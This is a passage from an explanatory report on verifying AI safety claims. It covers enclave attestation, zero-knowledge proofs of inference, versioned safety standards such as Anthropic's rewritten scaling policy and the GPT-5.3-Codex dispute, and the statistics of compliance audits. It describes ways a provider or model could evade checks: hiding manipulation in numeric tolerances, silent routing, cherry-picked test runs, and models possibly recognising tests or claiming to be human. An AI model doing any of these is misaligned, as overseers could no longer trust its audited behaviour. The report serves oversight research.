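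Large models don't fit in one enclave. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, therefore leave the model on ordinary GPUs and use the enclave only for spot checks. A model computes in layers, each passing its results to the next. As the model runs, the provider hashes the values that pass between blocks of layers and sends the hashes to the client. The client later picks some blocks at random, and the enclave checks the stored values against the hashes, recomputes those blocks with the agreed weights and compares the results.

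The provider must commit to the hashes before it knows which blocks the client will check. If it falsified 100 blocks out of 1,000, a client checking ten would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9^10). The method also covers fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, so a client can check that the provider used the agreed data. Recording the evidence lengthened fine-tuning by 11% to 28% for a model with 14 billion weights and by 18% to 36% for one with 8 billion. For the larger model, the evidence took up between 179 and 304 gigabytes of storage per 2,048 training examples.

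Recomputed values rarely match exactly, so the enclave has to allow small differences. Jin and colleagues found that with bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, a provider could hide deliberate manipulation within the allowed differences. They recommend using at least 32 bits when checking replies. The production formats that Song lists use 16 bits or fewer, so many providers would have to change how they run their models.

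### Proof without revealing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof lets a checker verify that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. Here the statement is that the weights matching a published fingerprint produce this reply to this prompt. The provider publishes the fingerprint once and attaches a proof to each reply, and the checker doesn't have to trust a chip maker.

Checking a computation can take much less work than repeating it. Most of a model's computation consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose someone claims that A × B = C, where each table has n rows and n columns. A checker can pick a random column, r, and compare A × (B × r) with C × r. This takes about 3n² multiplications, while multiplying A by B takes n³. For n = 5,000, that is 75 million instead of 125 billion. If C is wrong anywhere, the two results will almost certainly differ, as long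 as the numbers in r are drawn from a large enough range. Modern proof systems apply related random checks to the whole computation, and make the prover commit to its numbers before it learns which checks it will face.

Producing the proof is the slow part, although proving times have fallen quickly. *DiFR* (2025) reports that the 2024 system zkLLM needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), a later system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights. In November 2026, Anthropic and its academic partners released FlashProve, which proves about 110 tokens a second from the same model on one GPU. Solberg (2026) published another system in *Sable* the same month. The FlashProve figures below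 come mainly from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion weights |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds |
| Cost relative to running the model | About 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
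| Size of one proof | 18.8 MB | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one core |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The cost ratios have different baselines, so they don't show which system is more efficient. Solberg puts the price of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, but recommends *Sable* only for models with public weights, because about 20,000 proofs would reveal secret weights.

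A large service is unlikely to multiply its computing bill by 70 to prove every reply. It could instead prove one reply in 1,000, as long as an outsider chose which ones after the provider had committed to its replies. That would add 7% to 9% to the bill at FlashProve's rates. An audit would need even less computing, since at 110 tokens a second one GPU could prove a test with 500 prompts of 1,024 tokens in about 78 minutes.

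A harder problem is that the proof may be about a slightly different model. Computers round fractions at each step, so the order of operations affects the result. In a common format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Such a difference can change one token, and then every token after it. FlashProve and *Sable* avoid this by replacing the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the first choice of FlashProve's whole-number model at every position. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the original on 86.3% of next tokens.

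A provider would therefore have to serve the whole-number version to its users, and the auditor would have to test that version. This may be acceptable, since Solberg's whole-number versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of knowledge and arithmetic. But FlashProve doesn't cover the random choice of words that most chatbots use, and Anthropic has announced no plan to add FlashProve to its commercial services. Song claims to prove replies from unmodified services, including those that choose words randomly. That work is at an early stage. One proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds of GPU time, and Song has not yet finished the argument that this faster method hides everything it should.

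Some researchers accept weaker guarantees in exchange for speed. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a spot-checking method that commits to a computation in 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM takes 388 seconds to prove the same computation. Others prove different properties of a model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which concerns training, reports that proving takes 16 to 131 seconds for a 512-token check on models with up to 13 billion weights.

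### Escrow and later disclosure

A developer could combine these techniques in three steps. First, it would publish an identity hash for every deployed snapshot and run the model deterministically, so that anyone who later obtained the same snapshot could reproduce its replies. Second, it would run the tests for its system card, the safety report published with a new model, inside an enclave that records the full transcripts, the hashes of the inputs and an attestation. Third, it would put an exact copy of the deployed system in escrow, to be opened on conditions fixed in advance, such as freely available models having overtaken it in every dangerous capability that the developer tracks. Outsiders could then hash the copy and repeat the tests. Until then, zero-knowledge proofs could tie particular replies to the copy in escrow.

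Escrow lets people examine an old safety claim with better methods than existed when the company made it. A company that exaggerates today would also know that someone may later find out. But disclosure could come years after the harm, thieves would have a second copy of the weights to target, and the company could argue that the conditions for opening the escrow had not been met. Giving a regulator earlier, confidential access would reduce the delay.

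Even if a developer records the system-card run, it could run the tests ten times and publish only the best result, with a valid attestation. The public log therefore has to show every run that began, including those the developer abandoned.

### One result, from the test to the user

If the auditor's figure of 98.6% came from an enclave, anyone who relies on it has to trust the chip maker, because a dishonest maker could sign a false attestation. In the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues, the chip maker is Amazon, which also owns the computers. They suggest repeating the audit on chips from several makers so that readers can choose which maker to trust. But a single broken enclave could then leak the weights or the test questions.

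A chip may have flaws even if its maker is honest. Attackers can sometimes infer secrets from side channels, such as patterns in encrypted memory. Schnabl and colleagues also cite attacks that interfere with a chip's memory addresses or interrupt its work at chosen moments. Because the measurements include the firmware, a checker can reject versions with known flaws, but this doesn't protect against flaws nobody has published. Someone who extracted a chip's signing key could also forge attestations.

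The score would vary if the auditor repeated the test, since the chatbot chooses its words partly at random. The attestation proves that this run gave this score. This randomness also makes it hard to settle a later dispute by asking the model the same question again, so a user is better off keeping the attestation that came with the original reply.

Finally, attestation doesn't cover what happens outside the enclave, between the model and the user. If the self-harm filter runs on another server, the company can switch it off without changing any hash in the attestation. A router in front of the enclave could send half the users to a cheaper model. Those users would receive no valid attestation but, as with receipts from a log, most of them would depend on the company's own app to notice. Someone other than the company therefore has to supply the checking software, and auditors who plant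 conversations should demand attestations too. Attestation also doesn't improve the test itself. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that a behavioural test would miss some properties even on exactly the right model.

### When the model keeps changing

Companies frequently change their products, and each change produces a new hash that no audit covers. A company that changes its system prompt every few days could always be running a version that has not been audited.

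For a claim like the chatbot's, software can repeat the test for each new hash. At the prices Schnabl and colleagues measured, a test of 1,000 crisis conversations with replies of about 100 tokens each would cost $5.80 and take about 15 hours in their slow enclave, or 12 cents and eight minutes on a GPU. A leading model would cost far more to run, but its developer could easily afford even a hundred times as much. FlashProve's preparation takes 39 minutes per model, and the provider doesn't have to repeat it for a new system prompt, because the weights stay the same.

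Automatic testing gives the company many chances to pass. A version of the chatbot with a true rate of 97.5% should fail, but it has about an 18% chance of scoring 98% or more on 1,000 conversations. If the company tried 20 such versions and their results were independent, there would be about a 98% chance that at least one passed. Publishing every result would reveal the repeated attempts, and the auditor should also replace the questions regularly.

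The objection that test results go out of date is much stronger for capability claims. Skilled people may need weeks to find out whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, and no script can repeat their work overnight. It makes sense to rerun the automated tests after every change and to set in advance which changes, such as new weights or new tools, require people to test the model again. Urgent repairs need an exception, because a company that has just found its chatbot giving out a crisis line number that no longer works shouldn't have to wait 15 hours to correct it. The company could publish the new hash immediately, marked as untested, and add the test result the next day.

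## The case for public, versioned safety standards

Even with a complete log of the hypothetical chatbot's replies and knowledge of which model wrote them, an auditor still needs a rule to compare the replies with. People who would put standards first argue that no one can break a rule that hasn't been written down. They add that a company can hide any past breach if it can change the written rule without telling anyone.

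In the earlier example, the chatbot gave a crisis line in 95% of 1,000 conversations, below the 98% that version 1.2 requires. Editing the standard would be much easier than deleting failures from the log, which would risk detection. If the company changes "98%" to "95%" on its website, the same 1,000 conversations pass, with every log entry intact. The edit raises the number of failures allowed per 1,000 conversations from 20 to 50.

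### What a usable version needs

Suppose the company publishes the lower bar openly, as version 1.3. Outsiders can hold it to both versions if the standard has the following features:

| Feature | In the chatbot's standard | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1.3 | Two people cite "the standard" and mean different texts |
| Effective date | 1 April 2026 | Nobody can tell which rule applied on a given day |
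| Permanent archive | Versions 1.0 to 1.2 stay online | The company removes the text it broke |
| Change log with reasons | "We lowered the bar to 95% because..." | Readers can't tell a correction from a retreat |
| Defined terms | What counts as stating an intention, and as a crisis line | The company decides awkward cases after reading them |
| Measurable condition | At least 95% of these conversations | No result would count as a failure |
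| Rule on past conduct | The version in force on the day of a conversation governs it | The company judges old conduct by a newer, easier rule |

The rule on past conduct matters most when an audit covers a change of version. An auditor might examine March and April, for example. In March the chatbot gave a crisis line in 672 of 700 conversations (96%), and in April it did so in 291 of 300 (97%). The chatbot fails version 1.2 in March and passes version 1.3 in April. If the company pooled the two months, it would get 96.3% and could announce that the chatbot passed version 1.3 in both.

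The online archive of Anthropic's safety policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes an example of a company judging its conduct by the version in force at the time. When Anthropic replaced the first version in October 2024, it listed several ways it had fallen short of that version, including finishing a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. The new version extended the deadline to six months, so the same delay would no longer have been a breach. Because Anthropic reported the lateness against the old version, readers can see both the breach and the looser rule that followed.

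Readers can check whether the reasons in a change log justify the change. The chatbot company might explain that some users had said they were already on the phone to a crisis line, so giving them the number was pointless. That would justify exempting those conversations, but not accepting more failures in the others.

A company could still tamper with an archive on its own website. To prevent this, it could send a hash of each version to the witnesses who countersign its log.

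### Standards for models and standards for companies

A behaviour standard describes how a model should respond to people. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in May 2024, sets out whose instructions a model should follow when instructions conflict, and illustrates its rules with sample conversations. OpenAI identifies each version by date and keeps earlier ones online. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which replaced an older one in January 2026, mostly explains values and the reasons for them, and contains only a few absolute prohibitions. An auditor can count how often a chatbot refers people to a crisis line, but has to judge whether it showed real care for someone's wellbeing.

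Developers also use these texts in training, which can make it unclear which version applies to a model. A model may still be in service after the standard used in its training has changed. OpenAI acknowledges in the Model Spec that its models do not yet fully reflect the text. This is honest, but the company could also use it to explain any departure from the text. Each version should therefore state which models it governs and from what date.

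In a frontier safety framework, a developer promises to test its most capable models for dangerous abilities, and to add safeguards or hold a model back if it reaches a stated threshold. To check whether the developer kept its promise, an auditor needs test reports, security records and an account of who approved each release.

### How twelve frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assesses the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one after promising to at a 2024 summit in Seoul. It uses 65 weighted criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion has a checklist and a scale from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard). A commitment worded "we will" scores higher than one worded "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring,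 two others reviewed it, and the team published its reasoning for all 780 scores.

| | Median | Best company | Best practice from all twelve combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 28% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 51% |

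The last column shows what a company would score if it copied the best existing text on every criterion. For governance, most companies could improve a great deal by copying their peers. For analysing risks, copying would add almost nothing to OpenAI's score, so somebody would have to devise better methods. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Typical frameworks use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition that an outsider could check.

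Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, and Stelling and colleagues found that both had weakened some commitments without clear justification. In February 2025, xAI committed to notify law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies, but by August it said only that it "may notify" them. It also dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework defined one threshold partly by an example, a doubling of the rate of AI progress from 2020 to 2024, but version 3.0 refers only to acceleration from "historical rates". A company may revise its framework because it has learned something, and its internal practice may not have changed. But as Stelling and colleagues point out, outsiders can't easily tell adaptation from retreat if the company gives no reasons.

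The scores measure what companies promise in writing, so a careful company can score lower than a careless one that wrote a longer document. The scoring also takes judgment, and the researchers did the work at SaferAI, which had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. They disclose this, and readers can check the quotations behind each score.

### Anthropic rewrites its pledge to pause

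In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless it had measures to keep the risks acceptable. Once a model needed ASL-3 security, a set of protections against theft by criminals and similar attackers, Anthropic would not train an equally capable or stronger model without those protections, and it promised to "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

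Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. It would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates the steps Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations "unilaterally".

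A promise to delay survives in an appendix, for "highly capable" models. For now, Anthropic defines these as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The promise applies in two situations:

- Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
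- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs.

The old training rule depended on Anthropic's own models and security, while the new promise depends on what Anthropic believes about its competitors, which is much harder for an outsider to check. Even when a published version fixes the wording of a promise, the company may still decide when the promise applies.

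Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but these tests do not show that the risk is high. Longer laboratory studies take so long that more powerful models are available before the studies finish. Governments had also acted slowly, and one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards required at later thresholds. Anthropic also argued that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

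Critics reply that Anthropic had let people rely on the pledge. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute described the old policy as a promise to stop building AI tools if their capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them. Some critics say Anthropic employees repeatedly told them in private that the policy was binding. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that even when breaking a promise is the right decision, a company must answer for breaking it and for making a promise it was sure to break.

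In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund began with a negative view and became more favourable. They worry that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an open change to a promise the company would not keep. They also value the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must explain every three to six months why it thinks the risks of its models are justified.

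In this dispute, critics can quote the pledge and defenders can quote the footnote, both from the text in force at the time. The dates are informative too. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet do all the work of an entry-level researcher, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. If a model had reached that point under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to explain in detail how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed this threshold and kept only a higher one. The timing doesn't prove a motive. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says he had been pushing for it for about a year, and Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway.

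### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, it was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level, but it activated the safeguards for that level. There is a dispute about which safeguards the level requires.

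Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, sets out both readings. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, reads the framework as requiring special protection whenever a model is rated High in cybersecurity, to stop it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group says OpenAI broke its own framework by releasing the model without this protection.

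OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the extra protection only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It says that its tests and experts found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, and that it therefore didn't have to add the protection. It concedes that the framework's wording is ambiguous and says it clarified the intent in the model's safety report.

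Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the wording did not seem ambiguous to him. The Midas Project said that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release, and it also doubts OpenAI's finding about autonomy because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI says it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests.

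OpenAI may have meant the narrower rule all along, but it put the clarification in a report on the model whose compliance was in question instead of first issuing a new version of the framework. Someone who read only the framework would not have known about the clarification.

A standard can include a rule for settling disputes over unclear wording. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the company's own Responsible Scaling Officer or chief executive decided what an unintentionally ambiguous passage meant, and the company aimed to clarify it in the next update. Courts, by contrast, often read an unclear contract term against the party that wrote it. If published standards worked like that, the stricter reading would apply until the next version took effect. A developer that disliked that reading could publicly change the text before releasing its model.

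### What California requires, and how outsiders track edits

The Codex dispute matters legally because of SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026. It requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a framework for preventing catastrophic risks and to follow it. It also bars them from making misleading statements about their compliance. Stelling and colleagues note that a violation can cost up to $1 million, but that it is still unclear what counts as one. In February, the state attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing such laws, but would not say whether it was investigating OpenAI.

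SB 53 also requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material modification, to publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. This would address the main complaint about xAI and Google DeepMind, whose revisions came before the law took effect. But a developer could use a modified framework for up to a month before the public saw it, and the law doesn't require a public archive of old versions.

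Outsiders can track some changes to a company's safety policies by saving copies of its policy pages, or finding old ones in the Internet Archive, and using software to mark the differences. The Midas Project keeps a public record of changes to AI companies' safety policies. Only the company can explain why it made the changes that these comparisons show.

Anthropic's archive lists every version with its effective date and includes marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. It has none for version 3.0, which was a complete rewrite, though a comparison might have been unreadable.

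Readers also need the full text because they may disagree with a company about which changes are important. Anthropic calls version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, a minor revision to a footnote. The revision removed all sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with access to the systems that handle model weights, from the threats that ASL-3 security has to withstand. Anthropic made the change in the same month it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, on the grounds that the dangers in question did not depend much on theft by the few employees capable of it. That may be right, but a reader might still consider the change important.

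### Revising a standard often

Karnofsky argues that early standards should change often, because nobody can yet write good rules for AI systems several years ahead. A bad rule can divert effort from more useful work, and he thinks the old policy may have led Anthropic to focus on protecting model weights at the expense of more ordinary security. He also thinks people should judge each revision on its merits rather than presume it is a betrayal. He says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first policy if he had expected people to treat it as sacred.

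A company can revise a versioned standard as often as it likes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, its fifth version in less than five months. Some of these changes made the text easier to check. For example, version 3.1 clarified whether "two years of progress in one" referred to the abilities of AI systems or to the productivity of researchers, after readers pointed out the ambiguity.

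However, versioning makes it more embarrassing for a company to weaken its commitments, and a company that fears embarrassment may promise less or write more vaguely. Critics can best reduce this problem by treating a well-explained change differently from a silent one. Letting companies revise their standards silently would be worse, because nobody could learn from the revisions or tell whether the rules were improving.

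Frequent revision is safest when each new version applies only to future conduct and is published some time before any decision it would affect. If the chatbot company publishes version 1.3 a month before it takes effect, suicide prevention groups can object while the 98% rule still applies. The company can still make urgent improvements immediately, since it can always do more than its standard requires.

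Frequent changes also make it hard to compare results over time. An auditor can solve this by reporting the underlying rate as well as the verdict. If the chatbot goes from 98.5% under version 1.2 to 95.5% under version 1.3, it passes both times but has become three times as likely to fail a user in crisis.

### Passing a weak standard

A developer that writes its own standard can make it easy to pass. The chatbot company could publish version 1.4 with a bar of 60%, a precise definition of every term and a flawless change log, and then pass an honest audit. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, made a similar point to Nolan about SB 53. He said the law sets a very low floor because a developer can choose its own safety plan and change it as needed, provided it follows the plan and is honest about it.

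A developer complies with its standard if it does what the standard requires, and the standard is adequate if it requires enough. Stelling and colleagues scored whether frameworks contain certain commitments, which does not fully measure either compliance or adequacy. They point out that a company could score well for having a danger threshold but set it too high to catch a dangerous model before release. Anthropic's annual outside review checks compliance with the policy's main procedures, and the company states that the review will not cover "substantive outcomes".

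People who raise this objection usually conclude that an outside body must judge both. Anthropic largely agrees, at least for the long run. In version 3.0, it writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are adequate. Until then, it plans to ask outside experts to publish comments on its Risk Reports, including the quality of its reasoning. But it has to obtain such a review only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that the public could not judge the conclusions. Version 3.2 also allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic alongside its board, to request a review and approve the reviewers.

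For the chatbot, an outside body could ask clinicians whether 95% is good enough, whether the rule should also cover what the chatbot writes after giving the crisis line, and what comparable services achieve. It could set a minimum that every company's standard must meet. This is harder for catastrophic risks, where there is little experience to draw on and even the best frameworks score poorly on analysing risk. An outside body might have to judge the quality of a developer's argument, and competent judges could disagree.

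It therefore helps if the auditor gives separate verdicts on whether a developer meets its standard and whether that standard is adequate. A developer that narrowly misses a demanding standard may be safer than one that easily meets a weak standard, but a single "pass" or "fail" would rank it lower. The outside body also needs to publish its own criteria in dated, numbered versions. Otherwise a developer could lobby it to lower the minimum from 98% to 95%, and nobody could show that the minimum had been higher.

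## Testing a product's conduct against its published standard

Once a company has fixed the wording of a rule, outsiders can test whether its product follows it. An auditor turns a clause of the standard into test cases, or samples real conversations from the log, then grades the replies and compares the failure rate with the permitted rate. Any of these steps can introduce errors, even when everyone involved is honest.

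### Counting failures

The invented chatbot's rule is unusually easy to test because version 1.2 has a condition (a user says they intend to kill themselves), a required response (a crisis line in the next reply) and a permitted failure rate (2%). Before testing, the auditor writes down what counts as meeting the condition and what counts as giving the required response. Test cases should include indirect statements of intent, statements in several languages, and statements made late in a long conversation.

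If the auditor read every relevant conversation in a complete log, they would not need statistics, and a failure rate of 3.5% would break the rule. But suppose the chatbot now has 40,000 crisis conversations in three months, too many to read. The auditor draws 1,000 at random and finds 35 failures.

If the true failure rate were exactly 2%, samples of 1,000 would contain 20 failures on average. The standard error measures how much this count typically varies from sample to sample. It is √(n × p × (1 − p)), where n is the sample size and p the permitted rate. Here that is √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 4.4, so the excess of 15 failures is about 3.4 standard errors.

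| Sample and version | Failures found | Failures permitted | Distance from the limit | Chance of at least this many failures at exactly the permitted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 conversations, version 1.2 | 35 | 20 | 3.4 standard errors above | About 0.13% |
| 200 conversations, version 1.2 | 7 | 4 | 1.5 standard errors above | About 11% |
| 1,000 conversations, version 1.3 | 35 | 50 | 2.2 standard errors below | Very high |

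Seven failures in 200 conversations is also a rate of 3.5%, but a chatbot that exactly met the 98% threshold would fail seven or more times in about one sample in nine. The auditor should call this result inconclusive and read more conversations. The same 35 failures comply with version 1.3.

With a sample of 1,000 and the usual 95% confidence, an auditor could prove a breach of version 1.2 only if there were about 29 or more failures, and the company could prove compliance only if there were 12 or fewer. The standard should therefore state who gets the benefit of the doubt when the number falls in between. The calculation assumes that the conversations are independent, so 35 failures from six users who kept hitting the same bug would be weaker evidence than 35 failures from 35 users.

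### Choosing which conversations to read

Testers have to find the crisis conversations before they can sample them. If they take only the ones that the company's self-harm filter flagged, they will leave out the ones it missed, and the chatbot probably does worst in those.

Suppose the filter flagged 36,000 of the 40,000 conversations, and the chatbot failed in 360 of those (1%). The chatbot also failed in 1,040 of the 4,000 conversations that the filter missed (26%). The true failure rate is 3.5%, but an auditor who took a random sample of only the flagged conversations would estimate about 1%. The auditor therefore needs its own way of searching the log.

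Nobody knows how often real users write anything like an auditor's test prompts. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026), a study of seven models that had to develop ideas within set constraints, found non-compliance in 33.2% of single requests and 53.2% of conversations in which the user applied pressure. The failure rate in everyday use depends on how often users apply pressure, which these figures don't measure, so the auditor still needs the log.

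### When the grader makes mistakes

Reading 1,000 conversations is slow, so auditors often use another AI model as the grader. Its mistakes shift the result. If the grader catches a share s of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of compliant replies, then:

flagged rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging gives:

true rate = (flagged rate − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the 35 failures in 1,000 are the grader's flags, and the grader catches 90% of real failures. The corrected result depends heavily on false alarms:

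| Compliant replies wrongly flagged | Estimated true failures in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 39 |
| 1% | 28 |
| 2% | 17 |

The chatbot might be well over the limit of 20 or under it. False alarms have a large effect because compliant replies far outnumber failures.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) sets out this correction and recommends estimating the grader's error rates from a set of replies that people have also labelled. It also recommends a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from both the test and the labelled set. If the grader's false-alarm rate is about 2%, measuring it to within half a percentage point requires people to label about 3,000 compliant replies, three times the size of the audit.

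People can save work by reading only the 35 flagged conversations, which removes the false alarms, and a random 300 of the other 965. If they find no failures among the 300, the auditor can be 95% confident that the grader missed no more than about eight in the whole sample. But people make mistakes too, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that errors in the human labels carry over into the corrected result.

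### Testing until something fails

An auditor who keeps testing will eventually find an apparent breach. Suppose the chatbot exactly meets the 98% bar, and the auditor draws ten samples of 200. The chance that at least one sample contains seven or more failures is about 68%. An auditor who published only that sample would mislead readers, just as a company would if it published only its best result.

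Testing many clauses also raises the chance of a false alarm. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes an OpenAI test suite that covers 225 clauses of the company's Model Spec. If a model exactly met the permitted failure rate on every clause, and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 11 clauses would appear broken. To keep the chance of even one false alarm at 5%, the auditor would have to require a failure rate about 3.5 standard errors above the permitted one, and the chatbot's 3.4 would fall short. It is usually better to treat the first result as a lead and base the verdict on a fresh sample alone.

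An auditor can also prove that it did not change the test after seeing the results:

1. The auditor puts the prompts, grading instructions, version of the standard, sample size and pass mark in one file, and adds a salt to prevent guesses at the contents.
2. Before testing, it publishes the file's hash in a tamper-evident log.
3. It runs the test and publishes the result.
4. Later it publishes the file, and anyone can hash it and compare.

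To sample the log, the auditor can commit to a selection method and take its random numbers from a public lottery held after the company has published a summary of the log. This prevents either side from choosing which conversations are sampled.

A dishonest auditor could still publish hashes of ten test sets and reveal only the one that gave the result it wanted. To prevent this, auditors should number their hashes and eventually reveal every file. A company that runs the model on its own computers also receives the prompts during the test, even if the file is secret, and could train its next model on them. The auditor therefore needs new prompts each time or a sealed enclave. The hash shows only that the test stayed the same, so others can't judge whether it was fair until they see the file.

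### How models scored against their makers' texts

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution generally don't set a permitted failure rate, so researchers can measure how often models comply but can't conclude that a model passes or fails.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested a modest requirement, that a company's model should follow the company's own text when another copy of that model does the grading. The researchers took 46 statements from OpenAI's Model Spec, 49 from Anthropic's 2023 constitution and 23 from Google's rules for Sparrow, a 2022 research chatbot. GPT-4.1 wrote 20 test prompts for each statement, 2,360 in all, and the researchers tested 16 models from six developers. When a model from the same company did the grading, Anthropic's models complied 81.6% of the time, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%.

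Google's low score may be unfair because, as Chan notes in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, it is unclear whether the Sparrow rules still apply to Google DeepMind's models. The researchers also chose prompts likely to produce a mix of good and bad replies, so the scores don't show how often users encounter a violation. With only 20 prompts per statement, a compliance rate of 80% on any one statement has a standard error of about nine percentage points.

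OpenAI's suite, released in March 2026, has 596 prompts, each with a short note on what compliance means in that case. In one, a developer has told the chatbot to answer only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three. The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, scores each reply five times from 1 to 7, and the reply counts as compliant if the median score is 6 or 7. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute compliance rates too seriously, because they don't reflect how important each clause is or how often such situations arise.

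*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* describes a tougher test, whose early results Semafor reported in *Anthropic's AI 'constitution' shows early promise in regulating models' behavior, researchers say* (2026). The researchers split Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable rules and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197. They used Petri, a tool Anthropic (2025) released for testing models with AI agents, to put models under pressure over long conversations. They also searched for failures in single replies, then checked the flagged conversations against the text of the documents.

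The rate at which Anthropic's models violated the company's own constitution fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6. For OpenAI's models, tested against OpenAI's own standard, the rate fell from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2. The researchers could not tell whether the newer models had learned the standards better, improved in general or recognised that they were being tested. Some of the remaining failures occurred when a business had told a model to play a human character and a user asked whether it was an AI.

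GPT-4o failed 28% of OpenAI's everyday prompts but only 11.7% of the adversarial tests, where one would expect more failures. The two tests divide the text differently and count failures differently. OpenAI's test counts even a score of 5 out of 7 as non-compliant, while the adversarial study checked flagged conversations a second time before counting a violation. Outsiders therefore can't combine such scores into a ranking. Chan adds that even a difference between 95% and 98% adherence may mean little. Such a difference is meaningful for the invented chatbot because version 1.2 states exactly what to count.

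### Clauses that conflict or are unclear

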